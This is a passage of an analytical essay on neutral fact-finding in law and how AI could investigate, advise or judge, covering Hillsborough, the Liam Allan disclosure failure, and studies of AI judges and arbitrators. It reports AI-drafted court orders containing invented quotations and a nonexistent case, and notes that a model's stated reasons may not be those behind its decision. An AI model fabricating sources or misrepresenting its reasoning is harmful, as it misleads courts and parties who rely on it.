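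But the answer to "how" can be damaging. If a prisoner dies because the guards ignored a medical alarm, the inquest may end careers and help the family sue, so the prison has good reason to send a lawyer. The family can get publicly funded legal advice if they pass tests of their income and the merits of their case. Public funds pay for a lawyer to represent them at the hearing only in exceptional cases, such as when the right to life under the European Convention on Human Rights requires it.

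The inquests into the Hillsborough disaster are the best-known example of how neutral inquiry can go wrong. In April 1989, a crush at the football stadium in Sheffield killed 97 Liverpool supporters. Two sets of inquests reached opposite conclusions about the deaths.

| | First inquests, 1990–91 | Second inquests, 2014–16 |
|---|---|---|
| Period examined | Nothing after 3.15 pm on the day, because the coroner thought the victims were already beyond help | The whole emergency response |
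| Police evidence | The jury did not know that the police had altered officers' statements | The alterations were public |
| Families' lawyers | Most families who had a lawyer shared one barrister and paid for him themselves | The government paid for several legal teams |
| Jury's conclusion | Accidental death | Unlawful killing |

The second conclusion did not make anyone guilty of a crime. In 2019 a criminal jury found the police officer who had commanded the operation not guilty of manslaughter.

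So much had changed by the second inquests that nobody can say how much the families' lawyers mattered. The new evidence was probably more important. It came from an independent panel that the government set up in 2009 after years of campaigning by the families. In its 2012 report, the panel found that the police had significantly altered 164 statements and had removed criticism of the policing from most of them. It also found that 41 of the victims might have survived with better care, which undermined the decision to stop at 3.15.

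An AI investigator that read only the altered statements could easily have made the same mistake as the first inquests, because it would probably have taken the statements' agreement as a sign that they were reliable. It could have found every change in minutes if it had also had the originals. But somebody would have had to suspect the police enough to demand them, and the families had far more reason to do so than the coroner.

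A government bill known as the Hillsborough Law would address both problems. It would require public bodies to offer relevant information to inquests and inquiries without being asked, with criminal penalties for those that did not. It would also add lawyers to a neutral process by giving bereaved families free legal help and representation, whatever their income, at any inquest where a public authority is formally involved.

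The families are still waiting for public funding. The House of Lords voted for it in March 2022, by 136 to 112 according to UK Parliament's *Judicial Review and Courts Bill* (2022), but that proposal did not become law. Lawless (2026) reported in *British lawmakers approve Hillsborough Law to stop official cover-ups after tragedies* that the House of Commons passed the new bill unanimously on 14 July 2026 and that the Lords were due to approve it within weeks. On 26 November, UK Parliament's *Public Office (Accountability) Bill* page still showed it before the Lords.

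### Why people still needed somebody on their side

Representatives partly make up for an inquirer's lack of time by collecting medical records, noticing gaps in a form and asking the follow-up questions that a busy judge misses. An AI working for the tribunal could do much of this for everyone, including people who would never find a lawyer. It would help most in cases like Kerr's, where the claimant is honest and the missing fact is in a government database.

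Other parts of the job depend on loyalty to the client. Suppose a woman on disability benefits earns a little money each week by looking after a neighbour's child, and is afraid to ask the agency whether this affects her claim. She can ask her own lawyer in confidence, and the lawyer may tell her that the earnings are allowed but that she must report them. A neutral AI could explain the rule in general terms, but it could not promise to keep her answers from the judge it works for, and people who do not trust the system with awkward facts will leave them out.

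Somebody also has to challenge the inquirer. Kerr needed a lawyer to show that the tribunal had misunderstood its own role, and the Hillsborough families had to get the first verdicts quashed. An inexpensive AI advocate could do some of this checking, as it could with a joint expert's report.

Another problem at an inquest is that the other side has lawyers. A family might manage without a lawyer if nobody else had one, but an official whose job is at risk will want legal advice. Giving the coroner a better investigator would not change that, although it might leave the lawyers less to argue about.

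### AI in disability claims

The Social Security Administration started using AI long before today's language models. Its Quick Disability Determinations process uses a statistical model to pick out new applications that are very likely to succeed and for which medical evidence is easy to get, and staff handle these first. The model does not reject anybody, so its mistakes are relatively harmless, though people it overlooks wait longer.

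Another tool, Insight, checks the text of disability decisions at the hearing and appeal stages and alerts staff to possible errors before a decision goes out. Suppose a judge finds that a claimant cannot stand for long but denies benefits because the claimant could work as a shop assistant. Insight can compare the findings with the official description of the job and flag the conflict. It is a judge-side assistant only in the narrowest sense, because it runs after the judge has investigated and reached a conclusion.

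It is hard to know whether such tools make decisions more accurate. GAO found that the agency published targets for the speed of its hearings but none for their accuracy. The agency had dropped its earlier accuracy measures in 2009, when it moved the judges who did the reviews back to hearing cases. The estimated gap between strict and generous judges narrowed from 50 percentage points in 2007 to 45 in 2015. Officials suggested several reasons, including better data analysis, new quality reviews and closer public scrutiny after the fraud case. GAO could not determine whether the change was statistically significant or what had caused it.

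The agency is unusually well placed to test an AI tool properly because it already assigns cases at random. It could give the tool to half the judges in each office and have experienced reviewers check a sample of approvals and denials from both groups, without knowing which judges had used it. The reviewers would sometimes make mistakes too, but they could at least count missing records and contradictions.

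An AI could go further and recommend the decision itself, giving similar claims the same answer. The outcome would then no longer depend on which judge heard the claim, but the agency would have to decide how strict the AI should be. Past decisions are a poor guide. The average approval rate fell from 70% in 2008 to 55% in 2015, and GAO found a decline even among similar claims. An AI trained on the earlier decisions would approve more claims than one trained on the later ones, and the data would not show which approach was right.

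For claimants without a representative, checking the evidence before the hearing would probably be more useful than checking the draft decision afterwards. A tool like Insight, which checks the draft, cannot detect that a hospital never sent a scan. Before the hearing, an AI could compare the claimant's account of their treatment with the records in the file, request any missing records, and show the claimant the list in time to correct it.

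## Can an investigator for the state be made to look for evidence on both sides?

Unlike benefits tribunals and coroners, police officers and prosecutors have to build a case against someone, but many legal systems also require them to look for evidence that the suspect is innocent. The French investigating judge had this duty in the Outreau case, where it achieved very little. An AI investigator working on criminal cases would need a similar but more effective duty.

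### What the law requires

In Germany, section 160(2) of the code of criminal procedure requires prosecutors to establish both incriminating and exonerating circumstances, and to secure evidence that might otherwise disappear. Suppose the police suspect a shop assistant of taking 900 euros from the till, and she says she was at the bank at the time. The prosecutor must have someone check her account before the bank deletes its camera footage. Investigators must also collect other evidence she requests in her favour if it is important, but they decide whether it is important.

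The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, has the most demanding wording. Article 54(1)(a) requires the court's prosecutor to investigate incriminating and exonerating circumstances "equally". This presumably means making an equal effort for each side, since it cannot mean finding equal amounts of evidence.

In England, the police must follow all reasonable lines of inquiry, whether these point towards or away from the suspect. They can consider cost when deciding what is reasonable. The Home Office's *Modernising the Criminal Disclosure Regime* (2026) notes that the code of practice containing this duty formally applies only to police officers, although regulators, charities and companies also investigate crimes.

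### Looking for evidence and handing it over

American constitutional law mainly requires prosecutors to disclose the evidence they have, rather than to search for more. In *Brady v. Maryland* (1963), John Brady admitted taking part in a robbery that ended in murder, but said his companion had done the killing. The companion had confessed to it, and the prosecution kept the confession from Brady's lawyer. The US Supreme Court held that prosecutors may not withhold evidence that favours the accused and is material to guilt or punishment, even if they act in good faith.

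*Brady* does not require the police to look for evidence. In *Arizona v. Youngblood* (1988), the police had failed to refrigerate a child victim's clothing, which might have identified the attacker. The Supreme Court let the conviction stand and said that the police have no constitutional duty to perform any particular test. In 2000, a newer DNA test showed that the defendant, Larry Youngblood, was innocent. A duty to disclose can even discourage searching, because investigators do not have to disclose messages on a phone they never collected.

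A duty to search does not guarantee disclosure either. The International Criminal Court's judges halted its first trial in 2008 because the prosecutor had not disclosed about 200 documents that might have helped the defence. He had obtained them, mostly from the United Nations, by promising to keep them confidential.

The duty to disclose evidence is easier for an AI to meet than the duty to search for it, because disclosure only requires sorting material the police already hold, while searching requires working out what is missing from the file.

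### Did European judges make investigators objective?

In the 1970s, some American lawyers hoped that European judges kept police and prosecutors in check. Abraham Goldstein and Martin Marcus of Yale Law School interviewed prosecutors, judges, defence lawyers and scholars in France, Germany and Italy, and in 1977 they called judicial supervision a myth. Their *Comment on Continental Criminal Procedure*, published the next year, repeats the main findings. European judges did not control most cases much more closely than American judges did. The police did most of the investigating, and if the accused did not contest the charge, the trial rarely went far beyond the case file. These systems relied more on officials' belief in their duties than on supervision.

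Langbein and Lloyd Weinreb, a Harvard law professor, wrote a reply, which appeared in Turkish as *Kıta Avrupası Ceza Yargılaması* (Langbein and Weinreb, 2024). They argued that Goldstein and Marcus had invented a single European model and criticised real countries for not matching it. German judges, for example, were not responsible for preliminary investigations.

Langbein and Weinreb also thought that a prosecutor could acquire some of a judge's habits without a judge's supervision. French prosecutors and investigating judges train together, belong to the same profession and often swap jobs. French police prepare the file as evidence for the trial, and the defence can read it, whereas an American police report is mainly an internal document. In Germany, complaints against an officer stay in his personnel file and affect promotion. They described a German policeman who went to prison for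 hitting a boy during questioning about a neighbour's cat.

Goldstein and Marcus answered that one prosecution from seventeen years earlier proved little, and that American police and prosecutors also had legal duties and faced punishment for breaking them. They added that if the difference lay in training and professional culture, then Europe did rely on belief, as they had said.

Weigend (1980) still thought, in *Continental Cures for American Ailments*, that the United States might benefit from European practices. But neither side of the argument had measured how often investigators found evidence of innocence. Interviews can show that judges seldom checked the police, but not what the police missed. The German complaints system may well deter officers from hitting suspects, but it is much less likely to catch an officer who never looked for an alibi witness.

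The evidence is still limited. *Prosecutorial Accountability in the Rechtsstaat* contrasts the United States, where critics accuse prosecutors of suppressing favourable evidence, with Germany, where prosecutors face little such criticism. It attributes this partly to German prosecutors' different role. That is encouraging, but people may also criticise less because they know less. Grunewald (2014) writes in *Comparing Injustices* that nobody knows how many people German courts wrongly convict. One federal judge estimated, without supporting statistics, that probably more than 25% of convictions for serious crimes are wrongful.

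### 57,000 lines of messages

The English duties failed badly in the case of Liam Allan, a 22-year-old charged with 12 counts of rape and sexual assault. He could have gone to prison for more than ten years, as ITV News' *'Urgent' police review after rape trial collapses* (2017) reported. The best account is *A joint review of the disclosure process* (2018), by the Metropolitan Police Service and the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), which decides on charges in serious cases.

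A woman accused Allan in January 2016 and gave the police her phone. Allan said their relationship had been consensual. The officer in charge sent the phone to a police laboratory to recover deleted messages. The phone contained more than 57,000 lines of messages, which the officer searched without recording how. In February he noted that they contained nothing relevant.

Everyone who later handled the case relied on the officer. A police inspector sent it to the CPS without knowing what was in the messages. The prosecutor who approved the charges had the officer's note but did not ask about it. The officer then left the messages off the schedule, the list of relevant material that the prosecution holds but does not plan to use. A second prosecutor took over and did not correct the omission. When the defence asked for the woman's social media messages about the relationship, the officer thought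 a wider check was not "proportionate or necessary". Two successive prosecution barristers asked him about the phone, and he assured both that it held nothing relevant.

The second barrister gave the messages to the defence on 28 November 2017, after the trial had begun. Within two days, Allan's barrister had found some that, according to ITV News, suggested the woman had pestered Allan for casual sex. Because of these messages, the CPS dropped the prosecution two weeks later.

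The officer admitted that he dealt with so many downloads that he wrongly believed he had looked through the whole of this one. The review found no evidence that anyone had deliberately withheld the messages, and blamed "a combination of error, lack of challenge, and lack of knowledge". BBC News' *Met Police apologise for Liam Allan rape case errors* reports that the police did not discipline the officer, and that Allan thought the review had missed the real failures.

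An AI could have read every message before anyone charged Allan. But the case is also good evidence for using advocates, because the police had the messages for about 21 months, and the first person with a client to protect took two days to find the important ones.

Allan's case may not be typical. The Criminal Cases Review Commission (CCRC), which investigates possible miscarriages of justice, later examined how police and prosecutors had handled disclosure in a group of other cases. It found no evidence that any of the convictions it considered was potentially unsafe or had suffered from a significant and persisting disclosure failure (CCRC, 2021). This is somewhat reassuring, but a review of disclosure may not reveal evidence that the police never collected.

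### A duty for an AI investigator

Telling an AI to be objective would probably do no more than telling a person to be objective. A useful duty would specify what the AI has to do and how others can check that it has done it.

The AI should run two parallel searches. In the shop assistant's case, one would look for evidence that she took the money. The other would look for evidence that a colleague took it, that somebody miscounted, or that she really was at the bank. Both would get the same material and amount of computing, and neither would have access to the other's notes. A single search that considers both sides might settle on one early and still produce a report that looks balanced. Before either search starts, the AI should list any evidence that will soon disappear, such as the bank's footage, so that an officer can secure it.

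The AI should also keep a log of the lines of inquiry it did not pursue, with reasons. For example, it might record that it did not request the footage because the bank had no record of a transaction. If the shop assistant had queued for ten minutes and given up, her lawyer would see the mistake at once. The software that runs the AI should record which documents the AI opened, instead of relying on the AI to list them afterwards. A record like that would have shown that the officer in Allan's case had not read all the messages.

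The defence should be able to order searches without the investigators' permission. The prosecution should not see these requests, because they may reveal what the defence plans to argue or what the suspect fears the police will find. But a complainant's phone holds a lot of private material unrelated to the case. The AI could search the whole phone and release only the relevant passages, and a judge could rule on any that are disputed. A complainant might accept this more readily than having a stranger read everything.

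Finally, an independent body should score the AI on closed cases in which evidence of innocence eventually came to light. The body would give the AI the material the police held at the start and measure how much of that evidence the AI found. The cases should have had little publicity, because a current model's training data may include the outcome of a well-known case such as Allan's.

Nobody knows how much evidence of innocence a closed case contains. Biologists have a similar problem when they count fish in a lake, and their method would help here. Suppose the AI and a team of lawyers search the same cases separately. The AI finds 40 items, the lawyers find 30, and 24 items are on both lists. The AI found 24 of the lawyers' 30, or 80%, so a reasonable guess is that its 40 items are 80% of the total, which would be 50. The two lists contain 46 different items between them, so about four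 remain undiscovered. This estimate is too low if the AI and the lawyers tend to miss the same things, such as teenage slang.

| Part of the duty | What a court could measure | What would be hard to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel searches | Documents read and computing used for each side | Whether the search for innocence was equally imaginative |
| Log of lines not pursued | How often a random sample of them turns out to matter | Lines of inquiry that the AI never thought of |
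| Defence searches | How many the defence orders, how long they take and what they find | What a better lawyer would have requested |
| Scores on closed cases | The share of known evidence found, and the number of false alarms | Evidence that nobody has ever found |

False alarms matter because an AI could otherwise get a perfect score by marking all 57,000 lines as important. The scores would also measure disclosure better than searching. A closed file can show whether the AI finds a message, but not what a witness would have said if somebody had found and questioned them. To test searching, the testers would need staged cases in which they know what happened, like the filmed crime that Damaška proposed.

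### What England is doing with AI

Much of this is becoming a practical question in England. Jonathan Fisher, a senior barrister, made 45 recommendations in his independent review, *Disclosure in the Digital Age*, published in March 2025. The government responded in full in July 2026.

The most important change will be to the police code of practice. The government agreed to make clear that police and prosecutors may use technology to find relevant material and pick out what they may have to disclose, and that nobody has to review every item by hand. Police already use keywords and samples to search large downloads, so in many cases the realistic alternative to AI is a cruder search rather than a careful human review.

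| Use of AI | Position in the government's response |
|---|---|
| Blacking out personal details | Most police forces already have AI tools for text, and the government is helping them adopt tools for audio and video |
| Writing schedules of unused material | The government will run pilots before any wider use |
| Finding material to disclose | The government will amend the code of practice |
| Telling the defence which tools the prosecution used | The government agrees in principle but has not settled the details |
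| Giving the defence access to the tools | The government will explore a pilot for complex cases, in which judges could consider this |

The government is also investing £115 million over three years in AI and automation for the police, including a national centre to test tools. The police and the CPS have developed a joint procedure for using AI in investigations. A broader protocol is to follow, with input from defence lawyers and judges, and a new forum will agree on how to measure accuracy. The most useful measure would be the share of exonerating evidence that a tool misses.

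The Home Office was more cautious about checks on individual cases. Fisher wanted an officer to certify that any advanced technology had been set up correctly and used competently, but police and prosecutors had concerns, and the government prefers assurance for the whole organisation. Organisation-wide assurance would not have helped Allan. A tool can pass every national test and still miss the crucial messages because somebody loaded only half the phone's data. An automatic log would show this without making an officer vouch for software they do not understand.

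Fisher also wanted investigators and prosecutors to discuss lines of inquiry before charging anyone, except in motoring cases. The government rejected a universal rule because of the number of cases. In Allan's case, nobody on the prosecution side probed disclosure until eight months after the charge. An AI could at least flag obvious gaps in every case, such as a phone that appears in the officer's notes but not on the schedule.

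The government did reject Fisher's proposal that, in some cases, the prosecution could return a defendant's own material and leave the defence to search it for evidence that might help its case. A wealthy company might manage that search, but the shop assistant probably could not. The government's main objections were legal and practical, since returning a copy of a phone would usually mean extracting everything on it.

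### Whose AI is it?

The obvious objection is that an AI belonging to the police will serve the police whatever its instructions are, even if nobody intends this. The police decide which phones to download, which documents the AI receives and how readily it flags a message. False alarms waste officers' time every day, whereas a missed message causes them no trouble unless somebody else finds it. After enough complaints about false alarms, the supplier will make the tool flag fewer messages, and more evidence of innocence will go unread.

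If the police judge a tool mainly by the hours it saves, they will tend to choose one that finds less to read. The law firm HSF Kramer (2025) described Fisher's recommendations as designed to minimise needless administrative burdens on law enforcement. That is still a sensible aim, with around 20,000 devices waiting for analysis at any time.

Langbein and Weinreb would probably reply that an official can work for the state and still be fair, given the right training and career. The same could be true of an AI, whose developers can reward it for finding evidence on either side. But a defence lawyer has no more reason to take this on trust than Goldstein and Marcus had with officials. Outsiders can, however, test an AI on hundreds of closed cases before it investigates an open one, which no country does with its prosecutors.

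Ownership therefore matters less if the police do not control the tests. An independent body should hold the closed cases, keep them secret from the supplier, decide how much evidence a tool may miss, and approve any change to how readily it flags messages. The defence should be able to run the same tool on the same material, and a different tool if it has reason to distrust the first. With these safeguards, it would be reasonable for a police AI to search first. It should not be the only searcher, because even a well-tested tool cannot find evidence on a phone that the police chose not to download.

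The power to order searches would help only suspects who have someone to use it for them. England has paid defence lawyers for some work before charge since 2021, but the government admits that few claim the payment. The AI should therefore run the obvious searches for evidence of innocence in every case, even if no lawyer has asked for them.

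## Which neutral AI systems have been tried, and how well did they do?

So far, courts have mostly used AI to help judges sort files or draft text. A few arbitration services have an AI propose the decision. Nobody seems to have had an AI investigate a real lawsuit, so most of the evidence on how well AI gathers facts comes from simulations.

### Sorting mass claims in Germany

German courts receive thousands of nearly identical claims, for example from airline passengers whose flights were late. heise online's *Artificial intelligence in court* describes MAKI, a Lower Saxony project for such mass claims, as support for analysing files and submissions. For a late flight, such a tool might extract the flight number, the length of the delay and the airline's excuse, and group the claim with others from the same flight. The judge would still decide whether an excuse such as a storm is valid.

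IBM helped build two earlier German tools. OLGA sorts appeals over diesel emissions in Stuttgart, and Frauke assembles standard passages for judgments in air passenger cases in Frankfurt. *JudgeGPT* (Ferrari, Narang and Chien, 2025) cites an IBM case study in which some court systems cut processing time by more than half. That figure comes from the vendor and measures speed. Grouping claims can also cause mistakes. If a storm delayed most of a day's flights but one left late because its crew overslept, a tool that put all the claims in one group could lead the court to miss the only passengers who deserve to win.

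Anonymising judgments is a simple task and easier to check than most of a judge's other work, because anyone can see whether a name is still in the text. Hesse and Baden-Württemberg use a tool called Jano for this, and heise online reports that such tools already achieve higher hit rates than people in routine work.

### Drafting the decision

In China, a system called Same Type Case Reference finds similar cases and drafts judgments, according to Ferrari and colleagues. *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in the Area of Judicial Dispute Resolution* (Terekhov, 2026) describes other Chinese software that compares a judge's draft with a central database and warns the judge if the reasoning departs from established patterns. This could catch mistakes, but it could also discourage judges from treating unusual cases differently.

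*AI-Judicial Simulation* (Akdemir, Lim and colleagues, 2026) calls opinions "simulated judgments" when an AI helps to write them but the judge keeps ultimate control and responsibility. The judge's actual control depends on whether anybody checks the draft.

Lawfare reports that two American federal judges acknowledged that their staff had used AI to draft orders containing invented material. One judge's order attributed made-up quotations to the defendants and reversed the outcomes of earlier motions. The other judge, Henry Wingate, had blocked a Mississippi law restricting diversity programmes in public schools and colleges. In October 2026, an appeals court set aside his injunction and gave the case to a different judge. *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties* (Robinson, 2026) reports that Wingate's orders had also cited a case that does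 not exist.

The best evidence on ordinary use comes from Pakistan, which has fewer than two judges per 100,000 people, compared with 22 in the European Union. For *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) worked with the judiciary to build JudgeGPT, an assistant that draws on Pakistani statutes and judgments. They randomly divided 1,559 trial judges into three groups. One group got the assistant and training in how to use it, another got the assistant and a general course on technology and law, and the third got only the general course.

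Judges who had the specific training used the assistant about four times as much as judges who had access to it but took only the general course. Courts in a district with a typical share of specifically trained judges resolved about 1,848 more cases a year, 6.3% above the average. Appeal rates fell slightly, and the quality of the judges' writing did not seem to suffer.

This is good evidence that AI can speed up overloaded courts, but weaker evidence about accuracy, because a losing party may not notice a mistake or be able to afford an appeal. The judges also used JudgeGPT mainly to clarify legal concepts and help with drafting, rather than to work out what had happened. The specific training moved them towards tasks such as improving a text and away from open-ended legal questions, where errors are harder to spot.

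### An AI that proposes the award

In arbitration, the parties to a dispute agree to accept a private arbitrator's decision, called an award, instead of going to court. In autumn 2025, the American Arbitration Association (AAA), which administers such cases, launched an AI arbitrator for two-party construction disputes in which both sides agree to use it. Dominic Sinnott of the law firm Gowling WLG writes that the AAA trained it on more than 1,500 past awards and refined it with construction arbitrators and the consultancy McKinsey.

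American Arbitration Association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* and Georgetown Law's *AI Arbitration* describe the steps. In the damp cellar case, they would go roughly like this:

1. The owner files a claim and the builder responds. Both submit their documents, and the AI proposes a checklist of possible conflicts of interest for them to review.
2. The AI extracts the claims and summarises each side's case.
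3. The parties check the summary. If it states that the builder sealed three walls, he can point out that he told the AI four.
4. The AI analyses the evidence and the law, and drafts an award.
5. A human arbitrator with special training reviews the draft, revises or rejects it if necessary, and issues the final award.

The third step is the most original. Mayer Brown (2025), another law firm, explains that parties often feel an arbitrator has not understood their evidence or arguments, and that this step lets them check. It should catch most simple misreadings. But when the builder approves the summary, he confirms only that the AI stated his argument about the drain correctly, and he doesn't learn whether the AI accepts it. The draft award then goes to the arbitrator, who is the only person who can notice if the AI has weighed the evidence badly.

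The AAA's system also avoids the hardest kind of fact-finding. Mayer Brown points out that a documents-only service excludes any case that depends on witness testimony or credibility. If the drainage contractor's apprentice remembers a warning that nobody wrote down, the AI arbitrator cannot consider his testimony. The system also works only from what the parties submit.

The American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitration Explained* estimates that the service could cut costs by 35% or more and time by up to 25%. There seem to be no published figures on how often the human arbitrators change a draft, which would be better evidence of quality. In April 2026, the law firm Dechert reported that the AAA planned to add other types of dispute later that year, as well as a simulator that gives parties a trial decision. When the service was new, the National Law Review noted that no court had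 yet decided whether an award produced this way is enforceable.

Fortuna Arbitration, a company, wants to automate the whole process. *We Built Judge.ai. And You Should Buy It* (Gandall, Kieffaber and McLaren, 2025), written by Fortuna's chief executive, its technology chief and a co-author, advertises an AI arbitrator that costs a flat $10,000 instead of $100,000. It reports that a test on 100 hypothetical disputes found no invented material, no incomplete answers and two sources that did not support what the AI had cited them for. The test measured the quality of the written opinions, not whether the right party won, and the people who ran it had a product to sell.

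### The robot judge that Estonia never built

Estonia was not designing a "robot judge" for small claims, despite a widely repeated *Wired* report in March 2019 that it was. The Estonian Ministry of Justice's *Estonia does not develop AI Judge* (2022) calls the article misleading and says the public sector had never had such a project "or even an ambition" to start one.

The ministry was planning only to automate more of Estonia's simple payment order procedure for collecting debts, which accounts for about half of the country's civil cases. Software already produced and sent out the documents, and the ministry thought it could automate the rest. It was using machine learning only to transcribe hearings and anonymise decisions, though it did not rule out AI assistants for judges in future.

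Terekhov's 2026 article still lists Estonia as a country that has tested systems for resolving minor disputes with minimal human involvement. The difference between resolving disputes and issuing payment orders matters because payment orders are meant for debts that nobody contests, so a computer can issue one without deciding whom to believe.

### Deciding on facts that somebody else has found

Most tests of AI as a judge give it the facts and ask for a decision. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o, a 2024 model, a simulated war crimes appeal that earlier researchers had put to 31 American federal judges. The four versions of the case varied whether the defendant was sympathetic and whether the lower court's decision followed precedent. Someone who applies the law strictly should respond to the precedent and ignore the sympathy.

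GPT-4o did this, as law students had in the earlier experiment. The federal judges did the opposite. Posner and Saran tried various prompts to make the model behave more like a judge, but none worked. The result for the judges is less certain than the one for the model, because the 31 judges were split among four versions, with only about eight for each.

In April 2026, Posner described another experiment, about deciding which jurisdiction's law applies to a dispute. University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports that human judges were inconsistent and sometimes made mistakes, while the AI models applied the rules consistently and made none. Some of the judges' departures from the rules may have been legitimate discretion, because parts of this area of law are deliberately flexible. Posner still thinks AI is unlikely to replace judges soon, partly because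 the reasons an AI gives for a decision may not be the ones that produced it.

AI also seems to sentence more consistently than judges do. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* compares versions of GPT, Gemini and Claude with 123 retired judges on two fictional cases, one of rape and one of violence. The models' sentences varied much less than the judges' did.

But models can disagree with each other even if each is consistent. *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* tested five AI systems on whether somebody should break a contract for a more profitable opportunity if they could fully compensate the other side. For example, a builder might abandon the cellar for a better-paid job and pay for the owner's losses. GPT-5 recommended breaking the contract every time, while Claude Opus 4.1 did so 3.9% of the time. Both models date from August 2025. The study tested advice rather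 than judging, but it suggests that a court choosing a model would also be choosing a legal philosophy, at least for questions the law leaves open.

Not every test has gone well. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested models available at the time on the entrance exam for the Polish tribunal that hears disputes over public contracts. They averaged 72% for factual correctness but less than 40% for legal reasoning. Current models would probably do considerably better.

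### Finding the facts

Linna and Linna (2025), in *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning*, explain why success at applying the law may not carry over to evidence. Training on legal texts can help a model interpret a statute, but not determine whether someone was in a particular place at a particular time. A judge must also decide the case when the evidence is inconclusive, by applying the burden of proof. Suppose an AI estimates a 60% chance that the seal caused the damp. The owner would win in England, where civil courts ask only what is more likely than not, but lose in Germany, where 60% leaves too much reasonable doubt and an AI that picked the likelier story would therefore reach the wrong result.

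In *Ready Jurist One*, Jia, Yue and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing fact-gathering. They divided the information in real Chinese judgments among AI agents that played the parties, lawyers and prosecutors. Each of the 17 models they tested played the judge, and had to lead the hearing, question the other agents and give a decision. They then compared that decision with the real one.

| Model and release date | Civil hearing: required steps completed | Civil hearing: quality of judgment | Criminal hearing: correct charge |
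|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (November 2024 version) | 87.0 | 28.5 | 60.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 65.8 | 21.2 | 88.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | 24.0 | 12.4 | 76.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | Not reported | 0.8 | 1.4 |

All the scores are out of 100. DeepSeek-R1 had the best score of the four on simple legal questions, so ignorance of the law does not explain why it did so badly in court. Jia and colleagues attribute most of the failures to poor handling of the procedure and of the other participants. But procedure cannot be the whole explanation, because GPT-4o completed 87% of the steps in civil hearings and still wrote poor judgments.

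These models are about two years old, and AI agents have since become far better at long tasks, so the scores are a poor guide to what a current model could do. The design is still useful, because a judge who forgets to ask about the drain will lack a fact that the decision needs. It is less realistic about conflict, because the agents got their information from a judgment in which a human judge had already sorted out the facts, so the model did not have to do this from raw evidence.

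*Cherry-pick Override* (June 2026) examines more directly how AI judges handle conflicting evidence. The judges decided whether evidence supported or refuted a claim. Their instructions also let them answer that the evidence conflicted, but they underused that option. In one test, the AI listed the evidence for and against the claim before giving a verdict. When it wrongly gave a one-sided verdict on conflicting evidence, its list usually included evidence for the other side. Two models with downloadable weights listed such evidence less often, in 27 of 58 cases and 13 of 37.

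The claims did not come from lawsuits, where a court must eventually choose a winner even if the evidence conflicts. But a neutral fact-finder reports to someone else and does not have to choose. In the cellar case, it might correctly list both the missing compound and the shallow drain and then report that the seal caused the damp. A judge who read only the conclusion would not know that the evidence conflicted. Courts should therefore require the list as well as the conclusion, and let the parties see both.

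Incomplete files seem to have received even less attention. Researchers could easily build a basic test by removing the delivery notes from a closed case and checking whether the AI asks for them, decides without them, or invents their contents.

### The agentic referee

In *The agentic referee* (September 2026), Karin Schwartz, a California judge, proposed a way for AI to take over more of a judge's work without hiding it from the parties. She starts with disputes over discovery, such as a refusal to hand over documents. A single motion can involve dozens or hundreds of these disputes, and in the civil department where she worked until recently, the first free hearing date was more than four months away.

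Under her proposal, both parties would agree to submit the motion to an AI that the court has vetted. The AI would get the same papers as the judge and could not investigate anything outside them. It would consider each request and objection, apply the law, and propose a ruling with reasons. Both sides would see exactly what it wrote, and either could object to any part. The judge would then decide the disputed points independently.

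Suppose the cellar owner asks for the builder's delivery notes from every job in the last ten years, and the builder refuses. The AI might propose that the builder hand over only the notes from the last two years for jobs that used the same compound. If both accept, they save four months. If the builder objects, the judge decides how many years are reasonable.

Schwartz compares the AI's proposal to the memo that a court's research attorney writes for a judge. The parties normally don't see that memo, so they can't correct it, but they would see the agentic referee's proposal. The AAA's system lets parties check how the AI summarised their case, and Schwartz's would also let them challenge how it reached its decision.

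Schwartz would leave the most serious decisions, such as ending a case as a punishment for misconduct, to a human judge. The proposal also requires both parties to have lawyers of roughly comparable ability, because the process relies on them to find the mistakes. That excludes many of the people who wait longest for help, including those without a lawyer, although a good AI advocate might eventually make up for part of the difference.

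California's court rules, which say judges and staff should take "reasonable steps" to verify AI-generated material, may also be an obstacle. Schwartz argues that vetting the system, showing its output to both sides and having a judge rule on objections could count as reasonable steps. If the judge had to check the whole proposal before the parties saw it, the process would save very little time.

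The parties are well placed to notice errors that hurt them. A defendant would quickly spot an invented quotation attributed to them, as in the order that Lawfare describes. But the parties have less reason to protect other people. If the builder's records contain his former customers' home addresses, and neither side objects to disclosing them, the AI's ruling will stand. A court could have a person check any ruling that affects somebody outside the case.

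### Would the judge really decide afresh?

A judge who has read the AI's ruling may go along with it even after a party objects. According to heise online, the German government also warns that people tend to trust automated suggestions blindly.

Suppose a motion involves 100 requests and the AI gets 10 wrong. The parties object to 8 of those errors and to 12 correct rulings, so the judge has 20 rulings to review instead of 100. A careful judge might correct 7 of the 8 errors, leaving 3 in total, while a judge who usually defers to the AI might correct only 2, leaving 8. If a hurried judge working alone would have made 6 mistakes, the AI improves the result with the careful judge and worsens it with the deferential one.

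Nobody seems to have measured how often judges accept a wrong AI ruling after a party has pointed out the error. The evidence from human institutions is worrying, since German courts followed their own experts in 95% of cases, and the second investigating judge at Outreau signed a decision almost identical to the prosecutor's text. But judges follow experts partly because they don't understand the subject, whereas discovery disputes are about rules that judges apply all the time. The judge at Outreau also didn't have to explain why each of the defence's objections failed.

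The evidence on AI is more encouraging but less direct. In Pakistan, judges with access to JudgeGPT wrote opinions in which a detector classified more of the text as AI-generated, so the tool did affect their work. Yet their opinions showed little sign of new bias about gender or religion, and appeals did not increase. In the experiment on default judgments in California, people with AI help were more accurate than people without it. Harmful deference would have made them less accurate on average, but the higher average doesn't rule out cases in which people followed the tool when it was wrong.

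Judges also cannot use the quality of an AI's reasoning to decide when to doubt its conclusion. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (August 2026), people graded models' reasoning about cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The grades had essentially no relation to whether a model had predicted the court's decision correctly. Having a second AI grade the reasoning would not solve the problem, because three recent models agreed only weakly with the human graders.

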